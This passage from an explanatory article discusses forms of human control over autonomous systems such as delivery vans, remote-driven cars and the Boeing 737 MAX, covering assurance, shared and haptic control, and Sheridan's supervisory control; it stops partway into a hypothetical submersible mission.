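# Human control of autonomous systems: which forms are possible and how they are assured

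## What it means for a person to control an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, in an open environment, for some period without human input. Examples include driverless cars, survey drones, crewless ships, some weapons, and software agents that write and run code. People control such a system when they can influence it, before it starts or while it runs, so that events go as they intend. Parts of the problem are old, since aircraft, cars and factory robots have traditionally run under human control or supervision, as McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues point out in *The Safety of Autonomy*. They think established safety methods still apply but need additions, especially where machine learning is used for perception and decision-making.

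### The control loop

Engineers describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding, acting and observing the result. A room thermostat, for example, measures 17 degrees, compares that with the 20 degrees set on its dial, and switches the boiler on. As the room warms, the reading rises, and at 20 degrees the thermostat switches the boiler off. The loop is closed because the effect of each action appears in the next reading. A boiler on a timer runs for its set hour whatever the room temperature, and engineers call control without this feedback open-loop.

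A person can intervene in a thermostat's control loop at several points. Turning the dial changes the goal. A second thermometer gives the person an independent reading, which helps if the built-in sensor sits in a draught. If the thermostat needed a person's approval each time before firing the boiler, that person would intervene at the decision, and someone working the valve by hand intervenes at the action. Someone who comes home to a stuffy room and turns the dial down is responding to the result. A landlord who capped the dial at 22 degrees before the tenants moved in intervened before the loop started running. These interventions give people very unequal influence. The landlord never learns what the boiler does on a given night, while the person at the valve has taken over the thermostat's job.

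*Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) borrows from Antsaklis and Rahnama the view that every autonomous system is a control system in this broad sense. It has goals and pursues them through sensor measurements, feedback and actuators such as motors and valves. A vehicle runs many control loops at once. *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019) reports a common division into strategic, tactical and operational levels, which correspond roughly to choosing the route, deciding to overtake and holding the wheel steady. A person can therefore control a car's route without steering it.

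### Automatic and autonomous

The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* uses "automatic" to mean able to operate independently of human control, and "autonomy" to mean the capability to make decisions free from human control. These definitions are similar, and the difference depends on what counts as a decision. Here, a decision is one that a person might otherwise have taken and that requires some understanding of the situation, such as stopping at a red light or telling a pedestrian from a lamp-post. A thermostat is automatic, but hardly anyone would call it autonomous, because it makes no decisions of this kind.

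York's definitions give three signs that a system is better described as "autonomous". Its environment is open, like a public road, rather than closed, meaning well defined and understood. Its range of options is very large and possibly unbounded. There is also considerable uncertainty about what is happening or what to do about it. The York group concedes that the line is not sharp. A driverless train on a fenced track has few options and a fairly closed environment, but someone may still fall onto the rails.

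The maker of a kettle can list everything the kettle will do and check the list, but nobody can write such a list for an autonomous van in city traffic. This means nobody can control the van by approving its behaviour item by item beforehand.

A person can control an autonomous system even if autonomy means deciding free from human control, because that freedom applies only to particular decisions during a run. People can still choose the goal, the place and the limits, and whether there is a run at all. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) describes autonomy as a capability to behave without *direct* control by an operator, which leaves room for this kind of indirect control.

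### The forms of control, with one van

Picture an electric delivery van that can drive itself through part of a city.

Under **direct control**, a person's continuous inputs determine how the van moves. The person may sit at its steering wheel or drive remotely, using a screen and a second steering wheel at a desk some kilometres away.

Under **shared control**, the person and the automation work on the same task at the same time, and the van combines their inputs. In the version that *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) calls haptic, both apply torque to the steering wheel, and their combined torque determines the steering angle.

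Under **traded control**, the person and the automation take turns having full control. For example, a driver manoeuvres a van out of the loading yard, the automation drives it along the ring road, and the driver takes over again at the exit.

Under **supervisory control**, a person sets the destination and the limits, watches, and intervenes if something looks wrong, while the automation makes the moment-to-moment adjustments. This can overlap with trading, in which the person and the automation take turns. The driver may supervise the automation during its turn on the ring road, but is not supervising it if asleep.

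**Control in advance** happens before the van leaves. People decide whether it may run, on which streets, in what weather and how fast, and what it must do if a camera fails.

Remote assistance is different from remote driving, though the two are easy to confuse. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that an update of J3016, the vocabulary of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE, lists them as distinct functions. A remote assistant might tell the stopped van that the man in the orange jacket is waving it through, but the van still does the driving.

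One way to control the van in advance is to set its operating domain, the places, conditions and tasks for which its makers designed it and for which it has approval. SAE's term, quoted in ACT Research's *what is operational design domain*, is "operational design domain". The consortium AVSC wrote its guidance on describing such domains with fleet vehicles in mind that need no human intervention inside them. People exercise much of their control over such a vehicle by setting the limits of its domain.

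The minimal risk condition is the state the van should reach when it cannot safely continue, such as a stop at the roadside. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats SAE's wording, in which the purpose is to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. Some risk remains, since a van stopped just past a blind bend is still in danger and a danger to others. A draft amendment to the United Nations rules, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* archive, uses the more modest phrase "mitigated risk condition".

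### Two questions

John McDermid, then director of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, claimed in *Human control of AI and autonomy* (University of York, September 2019) that human control is always possible. For him, the remaining questions were which form of control is possible and how it is assured.

The first question is about the situation. Someone can override the van only if they have the time, knowledge and skill to do it. Otherwise, someone has to exercise control earlier. The second question is about evidence, and it is easy to overlook. If the van's owner installs a remote stop button, they have chosen a form of control, but they still need evidence that the button works when the mobile network drops and that somebody is watching at four in the morning.

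According to McDermid, the less directly people control the system, the more they rely on the technology to produce the outcome, and the more demanding the assurance becomes. For a van under a remote driver, the evidence has to cover the driver, the video link and the brakes. In the case he regards as hardest, the van must bring itself to the roadside, and the evidence has to show that it can still drive safely with something already broken, possibly the component that perceives the road.

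Assurance here follows the York definition, justified confidence in a property, which is narrower than the everyday sense that can include a promise. An assurance case is the set of arguments and evidence meant to demonstrate that property. The British government booklet *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* describes assurance as gathering evidence, often from different parties, and structuring it in a logical argument. Without assurance, according to the booklet, people may use a system while it is still unsafe, or start using it so late that the benefits have gone.

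For the van, the claim in such a case might be that a remote operator can stop it before it enters a closed road. The evidence could include trials with real operators, measurements of network delay and braking tests. The case also needs an argument for why these results together support the claim, and on which streets and in what weather they do.

Topcu and colleagues stress that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. It is not settled permanently, because if the streets where a system operates change, earlier evidence may no longer be relevant to the claim. The context also includes people and organisations. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) criticise safety assurance for often taking a narrow, technology-driven view, when an autonomous ship, for example, has to work with ports and docking services.

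On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted its first international rules for fully driverless systems, based on a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. They must also keep monitoring and reporting performance after deployment (UN News, 2026).

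### Authority, ability and exercise

An operator with a stop button may have the authority to intervene, meaning that the rules and the software allow it. Having that authority is different from being able to intervene, and both are different from actually intervening.

In a hypothetical example, the van travels at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second. The operator needs five seconds to understand the screen, and the link adds half a second, so the van has gone about 76 metres by the time the stop command arrives. If the obstacle was 40 metres away, the operator had full authority over the van but lacked the ability to prevent the collision. Ability includes skill, knowledge, and resources such as time and a working connection.

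An operator can have both the authority and the ability to stop the van and still not exercise control. If the obstacle were instead 300 metres away, the operator could stop the van comfortably, but might be looking at another screen, or might have seen it handle this junction many times and assume it will again. McDermid's University of York post mentions evidence that people may fail to sustain concentration and may be unwilling to override technology they have learnt to trust.

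Official definitions tend to cover only part of what control involves. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) assigns roles by the system's design, not by what the person is actually doing, so a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. In British law, section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), which was not in force when the Act became law, defines the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving vehicle as someone who is in the vehicle and in position to exercise control of it, but is not controlling it. That person may not be able to take over safely, for example at a bend after forty minutes of reading.

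A person can also exercise control without intervening. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) consider a person who monitors attentively and deliberately lets the system carry on. The outcome is the same as if no one had been monitoring, but the person would have prevented a defective output. Much of effective oversight consists of this kind of monitoring.

It is unfair to hold operators responsible for what they had no authority to change, and unwise to give them authority over what they cannot handle. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, treats ability, authority, responsibility and accountability as connected parts of one model because a person can appear to have full control in one of these respects but have no real control in the next.

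### Why "in the loop" settles so little

Much of the public discussion describes a person as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", usually meaning that the person takes part in each decision, watches and can step in, or does neither. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described "in the loop" as the present default, and many expected a move to "on the loop" as confidence grows.

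Writers disagree on what it means for a person to be "in the loop". In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), the term requires "constant and uninterrupted physical control", as when a person drives a car. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), which is about software agents, it means that a person approves every consequential action before it runs. Someone who approves each lane change before a self-driving van makes it is in the loop by the second definition but not the first.

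Baum and Laux try to improve the terms by defining them according to the person's causal role. "In the loop" should mean that the system cannot produce its output without the person, and "on the loop" that the system proceeds by default but the person can redirect it. If the operator doesn't respond, the van stays in its lane when it needs approval to change lanes, but changes lanes when the operator only has a few seconds to veto the move.

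Even with the definitions repaired, "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's role in a single function, not in the whole vehicle. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs confirmation for lane changes, picks its own route unless a person overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The same person is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can only adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. Software developers already assign human control in a similar way. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examines a public collection of agent set-ups, 36 per cent of which include human approval, mostly for actions that are destructive, financial or external, or that touch a live system.

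Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the phrase "in the loop" for most decision systems because it merges two meanings. Colleagues who are in the loop receive information but aren't expected to act on it, whereas a control loop carries instructions back to the machine. They accept that a remotely supervised robot has a real control loop, so their objection is weaker for the van than for, say, software that scores loan applications. But the phrase still doesn't specify what the person can see, when they can intervene or whether intervening has any effect. Nor does it establish that the person helps. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones.

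## Direct and shared control: when the person's own inputs move the machine

Someone at the wheel of the delivery van closes the control loop with their own eyes and hands. They see the van drifting towards the kerb, turn the wheel and feel the response almost at once. A remote driver does the same job through a series of devices, each of which adds a delay.

### The remote loop

Cameras on the van film the street. An on-board computer compresses the video and sends it over a mobile network to the control station, where another computer decompresses it for display. The remote driver notices a cyclist, decides to brake and presses the pedal. A sensor measures how far the pedal has moved, the network carries that measurement back to the van, and a controller in the van applies the brakes. The driver sees the van slow down only after the video delay.

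*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) describes a working system of this kind, built by the remote-driving company Vay. The car is a Kia e-Niro with extra cameras, antennas and modems. The driver sits at three screens with a normal steering wheel and pedals, and hears the traffic through headphones connected to microphones outside the car, but cannot feel the car move. The paper lists this missing feedback, along with delay and poor video quality, among the things that make it harder for a remote driver to know what is going on.

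Delay affects the driver twice. The picture is already old when it reaches the screen, and the van moves further before the command reaches the brakes. Suppose the two delays total 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, the van travels 2.7 to 8 metres in that time. If the driver also needs one second to notice the cyclist and move a foot, the van travels 16 to 21 metres before braking begins.

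When a braking command arrives late, the van travels further before it stops. A late steering command can also make the driver overcorrect. If the van has drifted half a metre to the right, for example, the driver may steer left, see no change because the picture is delayed, and steer further left. Both corrections then take effect, the van crosses to the other side of the lane, and the driver starts correcting in the opposite direction.

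A simplified model gives an idea of the limits. Let x be the van's distance from the middle of the lane, d the total delay, and k the strength of the driver's correction. The van's sideways speed at time t is −k·x(t − d), because the driver is correcting the error from d seconds ago. In this model, the van returns to the middle without overshooting only if k·d is at most about 0.37. If k·d is above about 1.57, each swing is larger than the last. The largest k that avoids overshooting is therefore about 1.8 per second with a delay of 0.2 seconds, but only 0.6 per second with a delay of 0.6 seconds. A driver facing a longer delay has to correct more gently, so the van takes longer to return to the middle. Real limits are tighter, because the driver's reaction time counts towards d and a real van takes time to respond to its steering.

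### Moving and waiting

In the early 1960s, William Ferrell, an engineer at MIT, studied how people cope with such delays by having them operate a remote mechanical arm through an artificial delay. They settled into a pattern that engineers now call move-and-wait, in which the operator makes a short movement, waits for the picture to catch up, and then makes the next one.

The waiting works because a delayed picture of a motionless arm is still accurate. After one full signal round trip, the operator knows where the arm is. Each movement between waits is open-loop, so its length is limited by how far the operator dares to move the arm without current feedback. Fine work needs many short movements, and so many waits. If a task takes eight movements of two seconds each, a three-second delay after every movement raises the total from 16 seconds to 40.

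This works for picking up a rock but not for driving in traffic, where a van at 30 mph keeps moving during the delay before the picture updates. Ferrell and his colleague Thomas Sheridan responded to long delays by proposing supervisory control, according to *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues. The first systems that engineers described as shared control followed in the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which also had to operate distant robots and had no automation reliable enough to run them on its own.

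### How remote drivers perform on public roads

Most research on remote driving has used simulators or closed tracks, often with untrained participants. Hans and colleagues instead analysed Vay's operations in Las Vegas between August 2023 and October 2024. Fourteen trained remote drivers, aged 23 to 31, covered 24,221.5 km. Vay limited the driving to mild conditions, operating only in daylight, on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, and never in rain, snow or ice. It also often avoided tunnels, where the connection tends to fail.

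The researchers counted harsh events, such as braking harder than 2.5 m/s², and calculated each driver's pace. Pace rose mostly over a driver's first 300 km and levelled off after about 400 km, at 21 to 25 km/h. Harsh steering, braking and acceleration became less frequent over roughly the first 600 km, though some measures rose slightly again between 800 and 1,000 km.

With only fourteen drivers, the margins of error are wide, as Hans and colleagues acknowledge. They also report some statistics that are hard to reconcile with steady learning. The correlation between experience and braking events is 0.37 over the first 200 km and falls to 0.01 by 500 km, which they take as a sign of smoother driving. But a positive correlation would ordinarily mean that harsh braking became more common as drivers covered more distance. The curves showing fewer events are better evidence of learning than these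 coefficients.

The study also compares two ways of preparing drivers for a particular area. One group learned the area road by road, while the other practised typical scenarios. When drivers braked harshly, the road-by-road group braked slightly less hard, averaging 2.89 m/s² against 3.08, and with less variation. But drivers with more than 500 km of remote experience covered about 77 per cent of the distance in the road-by-road group and only 9 per cent in the scenario group. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that experience may explain part of the difference in braking. Given such a large imbalance, it could explain most of it.

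Two of the three researchers work for Vay. That doesn't invalidate the data, which an outsider could hardly have collected, but Vay also chose which streets and weather to drive in. The results support the fairly modest conclusion that trained people can learn to drive remotely at town speeds in good conditions and keep improving for several hundred kilometres. Smooth braking is only an indirect sign of safety, because a person who has braked smoothly for months can still misjudge a gap.

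### Tesla's remote-driving crashes

Tesla's robotaxi reports to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, include cases of remote operators misjudging gaps. In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Electrek reported a minor injury but no hospital treatment. In January 2026, also in Austin, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car was carrying passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

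Three more crashes followed in 2026. In May, an operator driving a car out of a dead-end road in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes two from August. In Dallas, an operator driving a car between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, another operator hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph.

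Delay is an obvious possible cause, but its effect is limited at these speeds. During the illustrative round trip of 0.6 seconds, a vehicle travels about two metres at 8 mph, which could matter a good deal next to a kerb, but only 11 centimetres at 0.4 mph. An operator who touches a parked car at the lower speed has more likely misjudged the clearance, which is easy to do through cameras. The published accounts don't establish the cause in either case.

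Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, stresses that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. This is because the data consist of crash reports, which leave out takeovers that went well. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators drive, so nobody outside the company can work out a crash rate. The operators also get the difficult cases. According to Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, remote-driving crashes made up five of 43 robotaxi reports by November 2026, and in four of the five the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over.

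Even the count of five was hard to establish, because until May 2026 Tesla withheld the written narratives in its reports as confidential business information. In two of the five cases, according to Motorhead, Tesla did not record a remote operator in the driver-type field, and only the narrative shows that one was driving.

Waymo, Tesla's main competitor, told a US senator in February 2026 that it does not use remote driving. Its staff give only remote assistance, which the car's software can reject. Electrek points out one exception, a tool that lets a specially trained employee move a stuck car forward at 2 mph with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training. The design resembles Ferrell's move-and-wait, since a car moving that slowly can stop after each short advance until the delayed video shows its new position.

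### What counts as shared control

A remotely driven car could help its driver avoid hitting a parked vehicle, because it has its own sensors and can react without network delay. If the car adds its own steering to the driver's, the two share control.

Researchers have used the term "shared control" loosely. *A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) proposes one definition for driving, surgery, brain-controlled devices and the teaching of physical skills. Under this definition, person and robot are "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle", meaning that both sense the situation and act on it over the same period. The task must be dynamic, changing while they work, and either of them must be able to do it alone under ideal circumstances.

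The definition excludes several arrangements that people might casually call shared control. Traded control does not count because the person and the automation act at different times. A lane-departure alarm does not count because it only helps the driver perceive and leaves all the steering to them. Electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels many times a second in a skid, does not count when it works faster than any human could, because the driver could not do that task alone.

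The boundary is not sharp. Abbink and colleagues include powered exoskeletons and intelligent wheelchairs, which support people beyond their physical limits, but some users of those devices could not do the task alone under any circumstances. The phrase "ideal circumstances" is presumably meant to cover these users, but it does so only if read loosely.

The definition comes with three axioms, which in practice are design guidelines. Under Axiom 1, the design should combine the efforts of the person and the machine so that each directly perceives how the other is shaping the result, without waiting for the vehicle to move. A driver should feel through the steering wheel that the automation is turning left before the van goes left. Designers should also keep conflicts rare by modelling the machine's behaviour on how people act. When a conflict does arise, the person needs the time and the ability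 to influence the outcome. A brain-controlled wheelchair, for example, has to signal its next turn early enough for the user to overrule it.

According to Axiom 2, shared control contributes most to safety where conditions can quickly move outside what the designers planned for and the person must do more at short notice. It contributes most to performance where the person's ability is the limiting factor and the machine compensates for it. In both cases, designers have to make the machine's limits explicit to the person.

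Under Axiom 3, a system should be tested both inside and outside the conditions it was designed for. Abbink and colleagues admit that researchers, themselves included, had mostly tested shared control on the tasks it was built for. They believe shared control can avoid many of the known problems of traded control, such as operators losing skill and awareness, but say solid evidence was lacking in 2018.

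Later studies have mostly been too small to fill the gap. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control published between 2020 and 2024 in three leading robotics outlets. Of these, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually meant there was no proper user study. The rest had a median of ten participants.

### Blending the two inputs

The simplest way to share control is to take a weighted average. The person's input is u_human, the machine's is u_machine, and the weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the machine's share:

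u = (1 − a) · u_human + a · u_machine

If the driver turns the wheel to +10 degrees, the automation calculates −2 degrees, and the automation's weight, a, is 0.4, the van receives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2 degrees. The driver has direct control when a is 0, and the driver's input has no effect when a is 1.

The driver in this example asked for ten degrees and got about half. If they really need ten, perhaps because a child has run out from the left and the cameras have not detected her, they must turn the wheel to 18 degrees. They can't know that number, so they can only turn further and watch, which again means waiting for the vehicle's response. Abbink and colleagues object to blending partly because it hides what the machine is doing unless the designers add some feedback.

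They also argue that blending inherently gives the machine the final say over steering, but this seems to depend on a. Suppose driver and automation each command their maximum of 30 degrees, in opposite directions. The result is 6 degrees in the driver's direction when a is 0.4, and 6 degrees in the machine's when a is 0.6. So the driver can prevail as long as a stays below one half, but the driver doesn't set a. If the software raises it above one half during a manoeuvre, authority passes to the machine without any sign at the wheel.

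Raising a also weakens the van's response to the driver. The van turns by 1 − a degrees for each degree the driver adds, so raising a from 0.4 to 0.7 halves the response to the same hand movement. Abbink and colleagues warn that people may need significant time to adapt when the relation between steering wheel and road wheels keeps changing.

Blending works well when the person does not want to overrule the machine's contribution. Surgeons operating on a beating heart usually have to hold it still with a stabiliser. Researchers have tried having the instrument follow the heartbeat automatically while the surgeon works on a steadied image. The tip of the tool moves by the sum of the surgeon's movements and the tracking movements. The surgeon does not feel the tracking and has little reason to want to feel it.

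### Working out what the person intends

To help with a task, the machine needs an estimate of the goal. Designers may set the goal in advance, as in lane-keeping, where the target is always the middle of the lane. Otherwise, software has to infer it from what the person does. Hagenow and colleagues found 22 papers whose methods relied on inferring intent and 32 that blended inputs.

A common method is Bayesian inference, which starts from a list of possible goals and updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. In a hypothetical example, a powered wheelchair faces two doors, each with an initial probability of one half. The user then nudges the joystick in a way that is three times as likely if they are heading for the left door as for the right. The odds for the left door become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A second such nudge raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 0.9, and a third to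 27 to 1, or 0.96.

The software can make the machine's share, a, depend on this confidence. A designer who wanted no assistance when both doors were equally likely and a maximum share of 0.6 could set a = 0.6 × (2p − 1), where p is the probability of the likelier door. The machine's share would be zero at the start, 0.3 after one nudge and 0.48 after two. Other designers keep a constant, let the user adjust it, or make it depend on danger, so that the machine's share grows as an obstacle gets closer.

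Tying a to confidence can give the software more control when it has the wrong goal. Its probabilities always add up to one across the listed goals, so it mistakes an unlisted intention for one of them. If the user wants to talk to someone standing beside the left door, the software assigns a steadily higher probability to the left door and takes a larger share of the steering. The user corrects the course, but the corrections have less effect as a rises. Designers can reduce this problem by including "something else" as a possible goal or by capping a below one half, but both remedies weaken the assistance when the guess is right.

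### Haptic guidance

In haptic guidance, a motor pushes on the same steering wheel, pedal or tool as the person, who can feel the push and go along with it or resist. The two inputs combine at the control itself, not in a hidden step between the control and the machine's response.

The motor behaves much like a spring attached to the machine's target angle. If the target is −2 degrees and the driver holds the wheel at +10, the motor pushes back with a torque of k × 12, where k is the stiffness of the spring. If k is 0.2 newton-metres per degree, the torque is 2.4 newton-metres, which at the rim of an ordinary steering wheel feels roughly like holding up 1.3 kg. Most drivers could manage that without much trouble. Doubling k doubles the effort, and if the spring were stiff enough, the driver would nominally have authority over the wheel but be unable to overpower the motor.

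In haptic guidance, then, k has the same role as a in blending, but the driver can feel k. A driver who resists the guidance knows at once that there is a disagreement, and can feel its direction and approximate strength. For this reason Abbink and colleagues prefer haptic guidance for steering, and it fits Axiom 1 well.

Surgeons use a form of shared control in joint replacements. With the RIO robotic arm, made by MAKO Surgical, the surgeon moves the cutting tool by hand and feels resistance only when the tool starts to leave the area marked out in the surgical plan. Engineers call such a boundary a virtual fixture, by analogy with a ruler that guides a pencil.

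Drivers also preferred a haptic pedal in a study that Abbink and colleagues describe, which took place on busy expressways around Minneapolis. The study compared an accelerator pedal that pushes back as the car ahead gets closer with adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance by itself. Drivers' main complaint about the cruise control was that they had to switch it back on each time traffic had slowed below 40 mph. This is evidence about annoyance rather than safety, although a driver who is tired of switching a system back on may well stop using it.

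### When the guidance disappears

Drivers who get used to guidance forces on the steering wheel may steer worse without them. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter tested this in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (2015) with 32 people, who drove five trials in a simulator: one with no guidance, two with continuous guidance at normal and double strength, and two with guidance that came on only when the car was more than half a metre off its line. Towards the end of each trial, the experimenters switched the guidance off without warning.

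While it was working, every kind of guidance prevented errors of more than 0.7 metres. Continuous guidance kept the car closest to its line, especially at double strength. Drivers were more satisfied with continuous guidance at normal strength than with the simpler of the two versions that helped only when the car was more than half a metre off its line. When the guidance stopped, the steering of drivers who had received it continuously was briefly disturbed. This did not happen to drivers who had received help only beyond half a metre, presumably because they had been doing the ordinary steering themselves.

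A designer therefore has to choose between better steering in normal driving and a smaller disturbance if the motor fails. The after-effects were brief, which favours continuous guidance on a straight, empty road but counts for less on a bend with an oncoming lorry. Each driver also had only one trial with each setting, so the experiment can't show how someone would cope after relying on the guidance for a year.

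### The Boeing 737 MAX

An automatic function can also fail by pushing the wrong way while it is still running. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a 1960s airliner, killed 346 people in this way. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which lowered the aircraft's nose when it appeared to be pointing too steeply upwards into the airflow. MCAS did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the nose and the airflow. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down while the aircraft was climbing normally.

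The captain could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column that moved the stabiliser back. But five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS could start again, because the faulty sensor still gave the same reading. MCAS activated more than twenty times. Through repetition, it could move the stabiliser much further than the 2.5 degrees of a single push. If pilots took back only two degrees after each push, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees further towards a dive after five rounds. On the Lion Air flight, the captain largely counteracted these pushes. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

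On the 737 MAX, a pilot's instinctive pull on the control column was not enough to stop MCAS from pushing the nose down. The column moves the elevators, which are smaller surfaces hinged to the stabiliser, and a stabiliser tilted far enough overpowers them. On earlier 737s, pulling back also stopped the stabiliser's motor from driving the nose down. Boeing disabled that cut-out while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work when pilots were pulling back.

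MCAS doesn't neatly fit the definition by Abbink and colleagues. Pilots and software took turns moving the stabiliser, but they also acted on the aircraft's pitch at the same time. The pilots used the elevators while MCAS used the stabiliser, and the airflow over the tail combined the two inputs.

The Lion Air crash is a difficult case for the argument that people can manage a conflict with the machine if they can feel it. The pilots felt the column grow heavy, and the trim wheels beside their knees turned whenever the stabiliser moved. But they did not know what the force meant, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals. They were also dealing with several other warnings that the same sensor had set off. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing information and the reliance on one sensor among the contributing causes.

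The Ethiopian pilots knew more because Boeing had sent out instructions after the first accident. They cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as the instructions required. That stopped MCAS, but they then had to move the stabiliser with a hand crank, which the air loads at their speed made too stiff to turn. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing later limited what MCAS can do, and the US aviation regulator approved the changes in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts once per event instead of repeatedly, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

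### What the person has to supply

Direct control requires a person's full attention, and remote driving also requires skills that ordinary drivers don't have. Vay recruits people with at least three years of driving experience but starts them on private ground, where they get used to the delay and to possible connection problems. They then practise on public roads with a safety driver in the car. They also have to learn the area, including where the signal is weak.

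The demands of blending are less obvious. The driver has to learn how the vehicle responds when it only partly follows their input, and relearn this if the weighting between driver and machine changes. Haptic guidance requires hands on the wheel, enough strength to resist, and the judgement to tell a useful push from a wrong one. The 737 MAX pilots needed all of this within a few minutes, with alarms sounding, and they also needed knowledge that Boeing had not given the first crew.

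None of these arrangements frees the person to do something else, so a company with forty vans on the road under shared control still needs forty drivers. Abbink and colleagues accept that traded control may be better where the system can reliably recognise that it needs help and ask early enough, because the operator can safely attend to other things in the meantime.

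## Supervisory control: when the person sets goals, watches and intervenes

A company that wants to run forty vans with fewer than forty drivers has to let automation drive the vans and have people supervise it.

### Sheridan's strict definition

Thomas Sheridan, who had proposed supervisory control with William Ferrell, later gave it its usual definition. In the strictest sense, one or more people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information" from a computer (quoted in *Supervisory control*). The computer must also close a control loop itself, using its own sensors and effectors, such as motors and grippers (Sheridan and Hennessy's 1984 workshop report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*).

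In supervisory control, the person sends commands only occasionally but keeps receiving information from the system. Someone who starts a robot vacuum cleaner and goes out is not supervising it in this sense, because they receive no information. Someone driving a van remotely is not supervising it either, because the van would not stay in its lane without the driver's inputs.

The workshop report also allows a broader definition, in which a computer turns the person's commands into detailed actions and summarizes the data for display. That definition arguably includes any car with electronic steering, so the strict definition is more useful for distinguishing supervision from driving.

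Much of the early work concerned the sea bed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), now best known for its ten-level scale of automation, dealt with remotely controlled machines that have cameras and arms. Divers were by then working at dangerous depths. Many of their jobs were different every time, which ruled out fixed automation, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do them alone. Adding a modest computer to a remotely controlled arm was a compromise.

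In space, supervisory control was attractive mainly because it avoided delay. A computer beside the arm can react to what the arm touches without waiting for a signal from Earth. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, adds that a local computer helps even when there is no delay, because a machine may need to react faster than a person can to avoid a collision or keep hold of a slipping object. He also points out that many robots can be supervised from one station, though how many a person can handle depends on workload.

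Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes SUPERMAN, an experimental system in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the computer handled the well-defined ones. In an example program for removing a nut from a bolt, the operator guides the remote arm to the nut and presses a button to record the position. The computer then grips the nut, turns it 180 degrees and pulls. If the arm meets more than a set force, the nut is still on the bolt, so the computer moves the arm back, opens the gripper and repeats the cycle. If it meets less, the nut is free, and the arm can put it in a box.

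The operator chooses the nut and sets the force, and the computer closes the loop by testing the force after every turn. The operator can take over at any time by pulling on the control arm or pressing a stop button. But the control arm and the remote arm may be in different positions by then, and the operator can continue only once they match.

### Five roles on one mission

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Some of his lists add fault diagnosis as a sixth role, including those in Sheridan (2020), *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, and in a text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. A hypothetical mission shows why diagnosis might need to be listed as a separate role. A crewless submersible has to inspect five kilometres of pipeline and then return to its ship.

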